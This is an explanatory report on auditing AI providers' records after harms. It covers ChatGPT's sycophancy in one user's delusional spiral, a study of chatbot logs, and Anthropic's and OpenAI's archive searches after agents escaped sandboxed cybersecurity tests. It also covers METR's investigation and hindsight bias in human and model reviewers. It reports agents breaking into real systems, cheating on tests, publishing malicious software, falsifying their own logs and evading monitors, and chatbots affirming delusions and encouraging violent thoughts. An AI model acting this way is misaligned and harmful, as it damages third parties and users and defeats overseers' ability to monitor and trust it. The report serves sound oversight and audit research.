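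Adler also ran the log through classifiers that OpenAI had developed with MIT researchers and released publicly. Futurism reports that more than 85% of the ChatGPT messages he tested showed "unwavering agreement" with Brooks, and more than 90% affirmed his "uniqueness". Both classifiers measure the chatbot's conduct rather than the user's, so a high score would be a reason to fix the model as well as to check on Brooks.

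Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers that could detect the problem, but that their signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". The classifiers existed, but it is unclear whether they ever scored Brooks's conversation while he was having it. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) built them for *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, a study of how people use the chatbot emotionally. Each of the 25 classifiers in the original set is a written question that a language model answers about a message, an exchange or a whole conversation, such as whether ChatGPT called the user by a pet name. The team tested each one on a small set of internal examples, and it treats the output as descriptive statistics, not as a precise account of individual conversations. It also put the questions for the original set and an expanded second set online, so outsiders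 can run them.

Futurism notes that OpenAI had not said it used these classifiers on live conversations. Adler showed that the company could have detected the pattern with tools it already had. That is a serious criticism, but it doesn't show that a score existed at the time or that anybody ignored one. The percentages are also hard to interpret without the rate in ordinary chats. Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, said that the model was trying very hard to agree with Brooks, and the same version was presumably agreeing with many other people. Finding unwavering agreement in 85% of the replies to Brooks would be unremarkable if the classifier found it in 80% of ordinary replies, but very unusual if it found it in 10%. Phang and colleagues found that some of their classifiers fire far more often than others, so nobody can guess the ordinary rate from a classifier's label.

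The correspondence with customer support is stronger evidence of a failure. Brooks wrote to OpenAI repeatedly, described the psychological harm and pasted in excerpts. According to Adler, the replies were largely generic or irrelevant, with advice on personalisation settings, and support did not pass the case to the company's Trust & Safety team. An OpenAI spokesperson told Nolan that the chats involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since improved its responses to people in distress, which addresses the chatbot more than customer support. Like Doe's abuse notice, Brooks's emails were clear warnings sent to the company outside the chat, so a re-audit limited to transcripts would miss both.

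### Nineteen logs of delusional spirals

A single log can't show whether its pattern is peculiar to one person. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) collected 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations from 19 users. Some answered a survey that the researchers advertised on a private social media site, in public announcements and by word of mouth between September 2025 and January 2026. Others came through the Human Line Project, a non-profit for people emotionally harmed by AI. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, the model Adam Raine used. Brooks helped put the researchers in touch with participants, so this study is not entirely independent of Adler's.

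The team read samples from all the logs and drew up 53 codes for what users and chatbots did, such as a user expressing violent thoughts or a chatbot claiming to have feelings. They then cut the list to 28. The 391,562 messages were too many to code by hand, so a Gemini model scored each one from 0 to 10 on how well it fitted a code, given the three preceding messages as context. The threshold for a match was seven for most codes, but the team raised it to nine for self-harm and violence to reduce false alarms.

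To check the results, human coders labelled 560 messages without seeing the model's answers. The team measured agreement with kappa, a statistic that is 0 when coders agree only as often as chance would produce and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.613 among the human coders and 0.566 between the model and the human majority. Those averages are respectable for such a subjective task, but agreement was poor on some codes. On whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities, kappa between the model and humans was only 0.08.

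Two researchers also read every message the model had marked for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicidal thoughts (85%) and 82 of 133 for violent ones (62%). These confirmation rates come from logs full of crisis and delusion, and would be far lower among ordinary users. The checks don't show how many such messages the model missed, so 69 and 82 are minimum counts.

Moore and colleagues found delusional thinking in 15.5% of the users' messages. The chatbot presented itself as sentient in 21.2% of its messages and ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas in 37.5%. For messages that expressed suicidal or violent thoughts, the team looked at what the chatbot did over the next three messages.

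| Chatbot's response | After suicidal thoughts | After violent thoughts |
|---|---:|---:|
| Acknowledged the feelings | 66.2% | 59.6% |
| Discouraged the act | 56.4% | 16.7% |
| Encouraged or facilitated it | 9.9% | 33.3% |

The categories overlap, since a chatbot can acknowledge a feeling and discourage the act. The paper's introduction and chart report that the chatbot encouraged violent thoughts in a third of cases, but one sentence in the results gives 17%, which looks like the figure for discouragement used by mistake. The paper also reports in one passage that all 19 users expressed romantic interest in the chatbot, and in another that 15 did.

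The order of the messages is more informative than the totals. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely as usual to express it back within three messages, and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience. The rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long after a romantic message from either side as after other messages, even allowing for how far into the conversation the message came. The researchers call these findings correlations. The romance may have kept people talking, or people who were already deeply attached may have both talked longer and said romantic things.

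### What choosing logs by their outcome does

Raine's parents, Doe, Brooks and the 19 users all came forward because something had gone wrong. Moore and colleagues then dropped logs without evidence of delusions, so their selection guaranteed that all 19 would show delusions. All 19 also expressed friendship or affection towards the chatbot, which suggests that doing so is common among people who have had a delusional spiral. But the logs are very weak evidence of how likely a person who expresses such feelings is to have one.

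The missing quantity is how common the sign is among users who come to no harm. The strength of a warning sign is a ratio:

strength = (share of harmed users who show the sign) ÷ (share of unharmed users who show it)

Multiplying the overall odds of harm by this ratio gives the odds for someone who shows the sign. Suppose every harmed user tells the chatbot it is a friend. The ratio is 2 if half of unharmed users also say this, which makes the remark nearly worthless as a warning, and 1,000 if one in a thousand does. Studies of harmed users can estimate only what share of them show the sign, and even that estimate is unreliable here because the participants were volunteers. People still convinced by their chatbot have no reason to answer a survey about harm, so the sample probably over-represents people who stopped believing it or whose families noticed.

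Logs of this kind are good at showing the order of events. They can establish that a user's despair deepened over months, that a chatbot's reply came before a delusion, or that a warning reached the company while there was still time to act. Establishing that Brooks complained and got advice about settings doesn't require a comparison group. But when a log stops at a death, any rise in warning signs in the weeks before looks as if it led to the death. Other users may have had the same rise, followed by a fall and no harm, and their families have no reason to give the log to a lawyer. A re-auditor can therefore show that Adam Raine's flags increased before he died without knowing how often such an increase is followed by no harm.

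The same logs are weak evidence of what caused the harm, because even a complete log cannot show what the person would have done without the chatbot. A chat history also starts when someone opens an account, so it shows only what the user chose to type about their earlier life. OpenAI relies on such statements in its answer to the Raines' complaint. Moore and colleagues had no diagnoses or mental health outcomes for their participants, and many of the logs they received were incomplete.

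Comparison logs from people who came to no harm would help with estimating the rates, but only the providers hold many of them. Moore and colleagues ask companies to share anonymised records of borderline cases, where the use looked worrying but nobody reported harm, with independent researchers and health authorities. Leaving the analysis to the companies would introduce the opposite bias. Adler, quoted by Santa Clara University, warns that AI companies are more inclined to publish material that reflects well on them.

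## Searches of whole archives

A provider's archive contains the comparison logs that outsiders lack. In the summer of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both searched their archives on a very large scale and published much of what they found. Both searches covered AI agents in testing and training, not customers' conversations. The review that OpenAI reportedly promised Canada's AI minister would cover customers' messages, but only those that a classifier had already flagged.

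Records of tests are easier to search than customers' conversations. The company sets the task, keeps the whole record and has no customer's privacy to protect. The harm is also easier to define, since an agent either got into a stranger's computer or it didn't, and the computer's owner can often confirm which, whereas a conversation with someone who may be planning violence has no such clear sign.

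Both searches followed the same attack. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents were taking a cybersecurity test in an environment that should have been sealed. They got onto the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how to cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July.

### Anthropic's first search

Two days later, Anthropic began reviewing its past cybersecurity tests to see whether Claude had ever reached the internet from an environment that should have been closed. Staff found possible cases on the first day and stopped all such tests. By the second day they had identified three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) on 30 July. By then it had made contact with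 two of the three organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion.

The search covered 141,006 runs in which Anthropic thought Claude could have obtained internet access. The three incidents came from six of those runs, or about one in 23,500, and four of the six affected the same company. In all six, Claude was doing a capture-the-flag exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine and retrieve hidden text. Claude was told in the prompt that it had no internet access, but a misconfiguration in an environment built by an outside partner, Irregular, had left the connection open.

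Anthropic disclosed in September that the speed of its search had led it to miss a set of transcripts from runs that also had internet access. According to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had relied on an "agentic search", led by AI agents, because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose quickly. Staff noticed the gap only in August, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The missing set contained a fourth incident, from January, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into a third party's system.

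This error came before any reviewer had opened a transcript. Even careful reviewers cannot find a case that is missing from their list of runs. The 141,006 runs included only those that Anthropic then believed had access. The company has not said how many transcripts were in the missing set or why the agents missed it. The gap also led Anthropic to report in July that the earliest incidents were in April, but the January case shows that Claude was getting out about three months earlier.

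Anthropic does not describe any planned check that would have exposed the gap. The company found it because it had to put together a file for outsiders. This is a good practical argument for outside review, since preparing for it can expose problems before the outsiders read anything.

### From 481 million transcripts to four incidents

After finding the fourth incident, Anthropic widened the search to about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as in July. The set included all transcripts from its Frontier Red Team, which studies dangerous capabilities, as well as many tests unrelated to cybersecurity, sub-agent logs, and reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns by trial and error.

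Having a capable model read every transcript would take a great deal of computing, so Anthropic scanned them in two stages. It first searched for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses, which narrowed the set to 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude then reviewed those and found the same four incidents and no others of similar or worse severity. The four incidents involved seven runs in total, so fewer than one in a million of the reviewed transcripts belonged to a case that serious.

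Anthropic already knew of all four incidents when it began the large scan, and the scan found no others. The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models that reached the open internet* wrongly described the scan as necessary to find them.

The recall of a two-stage search is the first stage's recall multiplied by the second's. If the first stage passes on 95% of real cases and the second recognises 90% of those, the search catches 85.5%. Claude never saw the 472 million transcripts that the first stage dropped, so the search missed any real cases among them.

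The first stage looks fairly sound for this kind of harm, because an agent can hardly break into a computer over the internet without some address appearing in its record. A chatbot provider searching for plans for violence has no equivalent, because no string of text has to appear in every such plan. The second stage is more doubtful, because Claude had to work out what each address meant, and harmless capture-the-flag runs also contain many attacks on addresses. In a backtest, the reasoning in one of the incident transcripts led another of Anthropic's monitors to classify the environment as simulated.

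Finding the four known incidents again is a weak test of recall. A search that caught 80% of such cases would find all four about 41% of the time. At 50% recall it would do so about 6% of the time, so the result is some evidence against very poor recall. These figures assume that the four are a representative sample of the incidents in the archive. But all four happened in exercises built by the same partner, and Anthropic knew about them when it designed the wider search, so the search ought to find them. The greater concern is cases that look different, such as an agent that enters an outside system during ordinary coding work and never describes what it is doing as an attack.

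Anthropic's wording also does not rule out less serious cases, and the company gives no count of those. Still, the empty result is some evidence that intrusions like these were not common in training or in other kinds of test, since a search this broad would probably have found a few if they had been.

### A better test of completeness

METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety research group, used a stronger test when they examined the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's agents had set up an unauthorised message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there in under a week. Investigators therefore had a record of what the agents had done that was separate from their transcripts. The team drew 100 messages at random and tried to find the transcript of the agent that had written each one (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026).

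OpenAI had initially supplied about 285 transcripts, selected by searching for signs of the intrusion, such as mentions of Hugging Face or of the vulnerabilities involved. Fifteen of the 100 random messages concerned the attack, but the investigators could trace only three of those to a transcript in the set. OpenAI later traced six. It then repeated the exercise with around 300 messages about the attack and concluded that the set held only roughly 30% of the relevant activity, even though its staff had known which attack to look for.

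OpenAI then tried a much simpler rule, taking every transcript of the test from that week that mentioned the board's location. This produced 1,196 transcripts, bringing the total with the earlier set to about 1,300. The investigators drew another 100 messages and traced 93 to the exact action that had posted them. They matched six more to an agent in the set and could not match the last one. METR concluded that the agents in the larger set accounted for well over 95% of activity on the board, although their transcripts had gaps and captured a little over 90% of it.

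This test is stronger than finding known cases again because the search for transcripts did not influence which messages the investigators sampled. Anthropic might be able to run a similar test with network logs by sampling outbound connections at random and checking whether its search had found the transcripts behind them.

On their third visit, the investigators also learned from the extra transcripts that some agents had falsified their own records, so that the log showed one command while the agent ran another. An earlier sweep for deception had missed this. The investigators found clear evidence of it in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. All the examples they saw were small, obvious tests, but they could not rule out subtler ones.

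METR found altered outputs in transcripts that OpenAI had supplied, which is worrying for anyone who treats a transcript as a faithful record. In its own technical report, published the same day as METR's, OpenAI wrote that no tampering it had observed affected the logs that its graders or monitors ultimately see. That remark comes in a passage mainly about training, so the two reports may be describing different logs, but neither resolves this.

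### Using models as reviewers

Most of the transcripts were very long, often many millions of tokens (the word fragments that models process), so METR's team gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. This took about $400,000 in free computing credits from OpenAI. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and the investigators could check only part of it.

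The reviewing agents made errors that nobody caught for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. The reviewing agents also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under an innocuous description. The first reviewing agent did not make clear that this was deceptive. A second reviewing agent thought the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the submission.

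METR believes that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes, but that the investigation would have been completely infeasible in six days without the models. Anthropic used Claude to review 9.2 million transcripts and has not published an error rate for that review. If a reviewing model wrongly classified an intrusion as part of the exercise, the final count would omit it.

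### What the models said they believed

Human readers can make the same mistake. In July, Anthropic's staff read Claude's written reasoning, saw that Claude kept calling the internet a simulation, and largely accepted this as the explanation for the incidents. Anthropic concluded that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to an alignment failure, in which a model's behaviour departs from what its developers intend. It added that the models had been led to their belief "arguably reasonably".

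In September Anthropic withdrew that conclusion, writing that "we should have avoided making such strong claims about what Claude believed" based only on what Claude had said. The transcripts of the three incidents were the same ones it had read in July, but researchers had since run experiments on them. The researchers now judged that the models had interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on, and had pursued their tasks recklessly.

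Much of the evidence concerns Claude Mythos 5, which had published malicious software in a public library, where 15 outside systems installed it. Researchers showed fresh copies of the model each piece of output that the original had received during the incident, without the surrounding transcript. The copies judged 79% of these outputs to be likely signs of a real system, but during the incident the model had clearly said so in about 1% of its steps.

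The gap is large, but bias may not explain all of it. The original model's prompt falsely stated that it had no internet access, and the fresh copies had not read that prompt. Someone misinformed by a trusted source will reasonably interpret ambiguous evidence differently.

The resampling experiments avoid this problem. In resampling, researchers restart the model from a chosen point in the transcript, often after editing what it has just seen, and count how often it takes each action over many repetitions. They restarted Mythos 5 just before it committed to publishing the software, and added signs that the system was real. The share of repetitions in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead with publishing stayed at about 45%. If the belief in a simulation had been driving the model's actions, weakening that belief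 should have changed them.

When researchers inserted a line stating that the host was live on the public internet, the model never continued by the original route, but in 22% of repetitions it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing. So the model's view of its situation had some influence on its behaviour, but only once the evidence was unambiguous. Its answers also depended on who it thought would read them. It acknowledged possible real-world harm in 13% of answers to an ordinary question and 27% when researchers described the question as private.

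The researchers also examined the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text, using a tool that translates them into ordinary language. In 44 of 234 steps where Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated, the tool found an internal signal that the environment was real. The tool's output can be false, and Anthropic treats the result as inconclusive on its own. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being misleading, so the case for biased reasoning is much stronger than any case for lying.

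Resampling also undermined the most hopeful finding from July. An unreleased research model had stopped its attack after recognising a real company, and Anthropic took this as a possible sign that more advanced models behave better. When researchers restarted the model at the moment of recognition and let it take up to ten more actions, it backed off in only 5.5% of repetitions. It might have stopped later in the others, but stopping when it did in the original run was probably luck. A transcript records only one of the ways a run could have gone, and Anthropic's July interpretation was based on a rare one.

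In the third case, the evidence gave more support to the model's stated belief. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It continued about two-thirds of the time, and stronger evidence that the company was real made almost no difference to that rate. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the rate to 23%, and a firmer note from the operator cut it to zero. As its reasoning suggested, the model's behaviour depended on whether it thought it had permission, but it had never checked whether it did.

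A re-auditor can treat a model's stated reason as a hypothesis and test whether the model behaves differently when the reason no longer applies. Anthropic still trusts a model's written reasoning and its answers to questions more than its other methods, because researchers have the most experience with them, and it warns that edited transcripts may not reproduce the original conditions. A provider could rerun the chatbot's half of a customer's conversation in this way, but not the user's half. If a user says that a violent plan is for a novel, the provider cannot determine whether that is true by experimenting on the log.

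### What outside investigators could see

Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They read unredacted transcripts, including the agents' raw reasoning, and spoke in some depth with nine OpenAI researchers. They could request data but not retrieve it themselves. They could not query the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

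OpenAI set the scope, which ran from 26 June to 13 July and covered seven questions about what the agents did and why. The scope excluded the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, earlier incidents during training, and OpenAI's own investigation. OpenAI could also redact non-public information, apart from the broad terms of the arrangement. METR said these redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where its report notes otherwise.

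METR took no payment apart from the computing credits. It acknowledged, more openly than most auditors do, that its staff knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this affected some of their judgement calls when drafting the report and negotiating redactions. The staff stand by their substantive claims. This concern seems more likely to have affected tone and emphasis than counts such as the 93 traced messages.

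METR's agreement with Anthropic looks broader as written. It initially runs for eight weeks, covers transcripts from outside the period of the four incidents, and allows employees to share confidential information. In October, Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that Anthropic had given METR's researchers the same access to internal systems as its employees for safety reviews. METR does not appear to have published its findings on the four incidents by early December, so the account of Anthropic's search still comes from Anthropic.

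### OpenAI's early alerts

OpenAI searched its archive mainly to find out where the behaviour came from. It reviewed the reasoning, actions and final outputs from "millions of model rollouts", or runs, in past training and testing. In training runs that contributed to the main model behind the attack, it found that cheating and attempts to probe the surrounding computer systems became more common as training went on. Unlike Anthropic, it did not publish how many transcripts remained after each stage of its search.

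With the complete records, OpenAI could also compare the tasks discussed on the message board with all the tasks in the test, which a single log would not have allowed. Of the test's 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. This is good evidence that agents with apparently impossible tasks were much more likely to end up there.

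The report also includes a list of warnings that OpenAI's staff had received before they understood what was happening.

| Date in 2026 | What staff learned | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using a message board, and cases of forbidden internet access | No response described |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, and responders traced the activity to the test and to an improvised message board | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
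| 5 July | After a shared software service failed, responders found that someone had taken administrator-level control of it | Took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials and closed known weaknesses; tests resumed on 7 July |
| 19 July | A security tool raised an alert about unusual account activity | Began stopping the tests about five and a half hours later, and found the link to Hugging Face the next day |

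The agents broke into Hugging Face between 11 and 13 July, after the first three warnings. Monitoring had detected something in each of those three cases. People saw the message board in May and June. According to OpenAI, responders identified it on 27 June, but the leaders responsible for incident response still did not appreciate its existence or significance in early July.

Whether these count as missed signals again depends on what staff were required to escalate at the time. OpenAI is now developing a list of agent behaviours that staff must escalate, including unauthorised coordination between agents. If no such rule existed in June, the on-call staff may not have broken any. METR's terms excluded this part of the story, so the public has only OpenAI's account of it.

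OpenAI concedes that, "with the benefit of hindsight", some early signals could have triggered an earlier response. The appeal to hindsight seems fair for June, when the alert concerned agents scanning a network during a hacking test, which on-call staff could easily have taken for normal activity. It is too generous to OpenAI for July, because an administrator-level takeover was serious whatever happened next. OpenAI did treat the takeover as a security incident, but the fixes it lists for 5 and 6 July all concern the software, and it restarted the tests within two days.

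OpenAI says that knowing about the Hugging Face attack helped it find more of the similar behaviour in old transcripts. A search that uses this knowledge will find things that staff in June could not reasonably have picked out, so its results are a poor standard for judging those staff. A fairer assessment would require knowing how many similar false alarms the security tool raised in other weeks, which OpenAI has not published.

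## Experiments on judging decisions when the outcome is known

Since the 1970s, psychologists have measured how much knowing an outcome changes people's view of what came before it. They distinguish two biases, both of which can affect a re-audit. Hindsight bias makes a past event look more foreseeable than it was. Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result instead of by what the decision-maker knew at the time.

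Hindsight bias distorts reviewers' estimates of how likely an outcome was. Reviewers who know about an attack may read the attacker's old messages and put the risk at 30%, when they would have said 1% beforehand. Even if they accept that the risk was only 1%, they may still think badly of the colleague who closed the case. This is outcome bias, which distorts how they judge the decision, and correcting hindsight bias doesn't remove it.

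### How large the two biases are

Baruch Fischhoff published the classic experiments on hindsight in 1975, and a medical journal reprinted them in 2003 as *Hindsight ≠ foresight*. He gave students a short account of an unfamiliar episode, such as a war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal in 1814, and asked how likely each of four endings had been. One group read only the account, and each of the other four also read that a particular ending was the true one. Students who read only the account gave a British victory about a 34% chance on average, while those who also read that the British had won gave it about 57%.

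A false ending raised the estimates in the same way. Knowing an ending also changed which details of the account the students thought were relevant. In further experiments, Fischhoff asked people to answer as they would have without knowing the ending, and the bias persisted.

Attempts to replicate his original experiments have had mixed results. FORRT's online atlas, *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*, lists one success, from a 2021 study with 890 participants, and two failures, one of them from 2025. But the evidence for hindsight bias extends beyond those experiments. Guilbault and colleagues (2004), in *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Hindsight Bias*, pooled 95 studies and found an average effect of 0.39 standard deviations. At that size, the average person who knows the outcome gives a higher estimate than about 65% of people who don't. The bias is moderate, and many people will show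 little of it.

The standard work on outcome bias is Baron and Hershey's *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (1988). In five studies, undergraduates judged other people's medical decisions and gambles, and they rated the thinking behind a decision more highly when the decision had turned out well. The students understood that they had all the relevant information the decision-maker had, so they had no good reason to take a bad result as a sign that the decision-maker had overlooked something. Those who were asked said that outcomes should not affect their ratings, but they still rated decisions with good outcomes more highly. The first study had only 20 participants. *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (2023) repeated it with 692 and again found the bias.

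*Twin-2K-500* (2025) ran a larger test, a survey of more than 2,000 people that included one of Baron and Hershey's cases. A doctor decides to go ahead with a heart bypass, and the patient either recovers or dies. On a scale from −3 to 3, people rated the decision 1.66 on average after a recovery and 0.88 after a death, a gap of roughly 0.6 standard deviations. The operation's stated risk of death was 8% in the version where the patient recovered and only 2% in the version where the patient died, so the people who read about the death gave a lower rating to a safer decision.

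### Doctors, therapists and judges

Students rating unfamiliar decisions may be easier to sway than professionals rating work they know. Caplan, Posner and Cheney (1991), in *Effect of outcome on physician judgments of appropriateness of care*, tested this with 112 practising anaesthetists. They took 21 real cases in which a patient was injured under anaesthesia and wrote a second version of each, changing only the severity of the injury. If the original injury was temporary, they made it permanent, and vice versa.

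The share of ratings that called the care appropriate fell by 31 percentage points when the researchers changed a temporary injury to a permanent one, and rose by 28 points when they made the opposite change. The difference was statistically significant in 15 of the 21 cases. Cheney explained in APSF's *Mortality/Morbidity Committee Reviews International Safety Studies* that the researchers ran the test because their long-running review of malpractice claims depended on independent reviewers' opinions. No AI provider appears to have published a similar test of its own reviewers.

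Every patient in those cases was harmed, so the shift of about 30 points came only from the severity of the harm. In a re-audit, the same closed case would probably look worse after eight deaths than after one broken arm.

The experiment closest to a referral decision concerns therapists. California's *Tarasoff* ruling requires a therapist who determines that a patient may be dangerous to take steps to protect potential victims. In *Determinations of Negligence and the Hindsight Bias*, Labine and Labine (1996) asked 297 local residents to read about the treatment of such patients. The therapist's conduct was the same in all three versions, but one said that the patient became violent, another said that the patient did not, and a third gave no outcome. Roughly a quarter of those who read that the patient became violent found the therapist negligent, compared with fewer than one in ten in each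 of the other groups.

Like the therapist, a provider's reviewer has to decide from someone's words whether to alert others. But the therapist has met the patient, can ask more questions, and has a legal duty that Canadian law did not impose on OpenAI. The effect probably runs in the same direction for reviewers, but its size may differ.

Knowing the outcome had less effect on professionals in *Hindsight bias among psychiatrists*, in which 235 psychiatrists reviewed invented cases of patients with suicidal or homicidal thoughts. Half of them learned that a suicide or killing had followed soon after the patient's release. This knowledge affected their estimates of the risk but not their judgement of whether the care had met the professional standard. One possible reason is that doctors are reluctant to call a colleague negligent, whatever the outcome. However, Caplan's anaesthetists were also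 judging their own profession, and the outcome strongly affected their judgements.

The psychiatrists' result is only partly reassuring for a re-audit. Under OpenAI's referral test, a reviewer has to estimate whether a risk to others is imminent and credible, and the psychiatrists made their mistakes in estimating risk. Reviewers applying a professional standard of care can also check other things, such as whether the doctor asked the right questions, but far fewer such checks are available when a referral rule consists mostly of a risk estimate.

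Oeberst and Goeckenjan found in 2016 that hindsight also biased professional judges' findings of negligence, according to Palo Alto University's *Negligence Judgments by Judges Biased by Hindsight*. Bernstein (2016), in *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight*, suspects that hindsight biased an Italian court that sentenced a group of scientists and a former official to six years in jail for failing to warn the public of an earthquake. An appeal court acquitted the scientists in 2014. A judge who orders a provider to produce its records will get better evidence than a grieving family has but, like the family, will already know the outcome.

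### Cancers on earlier images

Radiology provides something close to a field test of how knowing the outcome affects judgment. When a scan shows a cancer, the hospital often has an earlier image of the same patient that a radiologist judged normal. A second radiologist can review the old image knowing where the tumour later appeared, and a third can review it without that knowledge.

Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000), in *Potential Contribution of Computer-aided Detection to the Sensitivity of Screening Mammography*, studied 427 earlier mammograms of women whose breast cancer was found at a later screening. Radiologists who had the later images could see the cancer on 67% of the earlier ones. Radiologists who did not know whether there was a cancer, or where, would have called back only 27% of the women. Harvey, Fajardo and Innis (1993), in *Previous Mammograms in Patients with Impalpable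 Breast Carcinoma*, found a smaller drop in 73 patients, from 75% to 41%.

Hindsight explains only part of the drop in the larger study, because the two groups answered different questions. A mark can be visible without being suspicious enough to justify calling a woman back. Reviewers in a re-audit can easily make the same switch. They ask whether there were signs, which nearly any long account of an angry person will contain, and then treat the answer as if they had asked whether someone should have acted.

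In both studies, radiologists who did not know the outcome still found an earlier image suspicious for between a quarter and two-fifths of these women. Those look like real misses, or at least cases that many competent readers would have caught.

A reader who knows that every image came from a woman with cancer will keep searching until something turns up, even if the cancer's location is hidden. Mixing in images from healthy women removes that hint. It also shows how many healthy women the same readers would call back, which neither pair of percentages can show.

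A reviewer who knows the outcome also knows where to look in a transcript, although it has no single spot to point at. If the attack took place at a shopping centre, everyone will quote a question from March about its opening hours, even if the user asked it among forty others about bus routes and shoes.

### Remedies

The easiest remedy, warning people about hindsight, has worked poorly. In *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, Kamin and Rachlinski (1995) asked people about a city that had to decide whether to pay for precautions against a flood. Among people who judged the decision in advance, 24% thought the city should pay. Among those who knew that a flood had followed, 57% found the city negligent for not paying. In a third group, who knew about the flood but were explicitly told to guard against hindsight, 56% found the city negligent.

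Asking reviewers to consider other outcomes works somewhat better. Arkes and colleagues (1988), in *Eliminating the Hindsight Bias*, gave 194 neuropsychologists a case history with three possible diagnoses and told some of them which one was correct. Fewer of them showed the bias when they had to write down one reason why each diagnosis might have been right. A reviewer in a re-audit could write down why the user might have been a novelist, a bored teenager or someone who would soon calm down. But Sanna, Schwarz and Stocker (2002), in *When Debiasing Backfires*, found that people who had to list ten alternatives became more biased, apparently because they struggled to think of ten and took the difficulty as a sign that the real outcome had been inevitable.

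Cutting the record off at the date of the decision is necessary to keep reviewers from judging the June 2025 decision about Van Rootselaar's account by messages from the following winter. But the cutoff does little by itself to reduce bias from knowing the outcome. Fischhoff's students all read the same account of the war, and Caplan's anaesthetists read identical descriptions of the care. The outcome was the only later fact either group had, and it was enough to bias their judgments.

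Summaries also have to leave out knowledge of the outcome. *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?* (2026) examined patient summaries used to test whether a model can reach a diagnosis. Someone who already knew the diagnosis may have written such a summary. Deleting disease names would not remove most of the strongest clues, which were symptom descriptions, synonyms and abbreviations. The audit could not establish how much of this wording reflected hindsight and how much was ordinary medical information, and a name filter can't separate them either. In a re-audit, it is safer to give reviewers the original messages, because a summary written after the attack will probably include the worst lines even if it never mentions the attack.

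Applying the rules in force at the time of the conversation is more a matter of fairness than of psychology, and no experiment appears to have tested whether it reduces either bias. It should help most when the rule is specific. If a rule requires a named target and a date, reviewers can check for both even when they know the outcome. A rule that uses the word "imminent" leaves much more room for the outcome to influence their answer.

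The remaining option, blinding, has the strongest support. It keeps the outcome from reviewers, so they don't have to correct for a bias they may not notice. The practical difficulty is ensuring that they really don't know the outcome.

### Models as judges

Providers increasingly use AI models for this kind of reading, as Anthropic and METR did in the archive searches. A model seems easier to blind than a person because a provider can start a fresh copy with no knowledge of the incident. Research from 2025 and 2026 suggests that this works only if the provider controls what the copy is shown and what it learned in training.

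Models can have these biases. Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, tested 20 models of that time for 30 human biases, including hindsight bias, and found each bias in at least some of the models. Jhang (2026) found almost the opposite in *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments*. Jhang gave models 90 short everyday situations and asked how likely a certain outcome was in each. Some copies received only the situation. Jhang told others that the outcome had happened, but asked them to set it aside and judge from the situation alone.

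The informed copies of GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash gave slightly lower probabilities than the uninformed ones, as if they had over-corrected. Gemini's were about two points lower at low reasoning effort and four points lower at high effort. The result also depended on how Jhang asked the question. The over-correction disappeared when the high-effort Gemini had to give five weighted estimates instead of one, and Sonnet's estimates rose by about four points when Jhang left out the instruction to set the outcome aside. These shifts are small, the items were harmless, and none required the model to judge a person's decision. The results suggest that a current model doesn't necessarily show ordinary hindsight bias, but they are weak evidence about how it would read 300 pages from someone who went on to kill.

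*Endpoint-Conditioned Process Value* (2026) found outcome bias in models that score how well an AI agent went about a task. For both of the judges tested for this, seeing whether the agent had succeeded moved the score more than the evidence about how it had worked. When the outcome was hidden, four judges with 4 to 14 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) added nothing detectable to what the outcome and cost already showed, but a judge with 32 billion did add something. Hiding the outcome from a weak reviewer may therefore remove the bias but leave the reviewer unable to tell the cases apart.

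Earlier verdicts can bias a model as well. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) tested the effect of leaving a previous score in the text that a judge model reads. Neither step-by-step reasoning nor an explicit warning reduced the bias in the case where the researchers tried them. A provider that uses a model to re-read old accounts should therefore remove the original classifier scores and the record of the ban, and add them back only after the model has given its own verdict.

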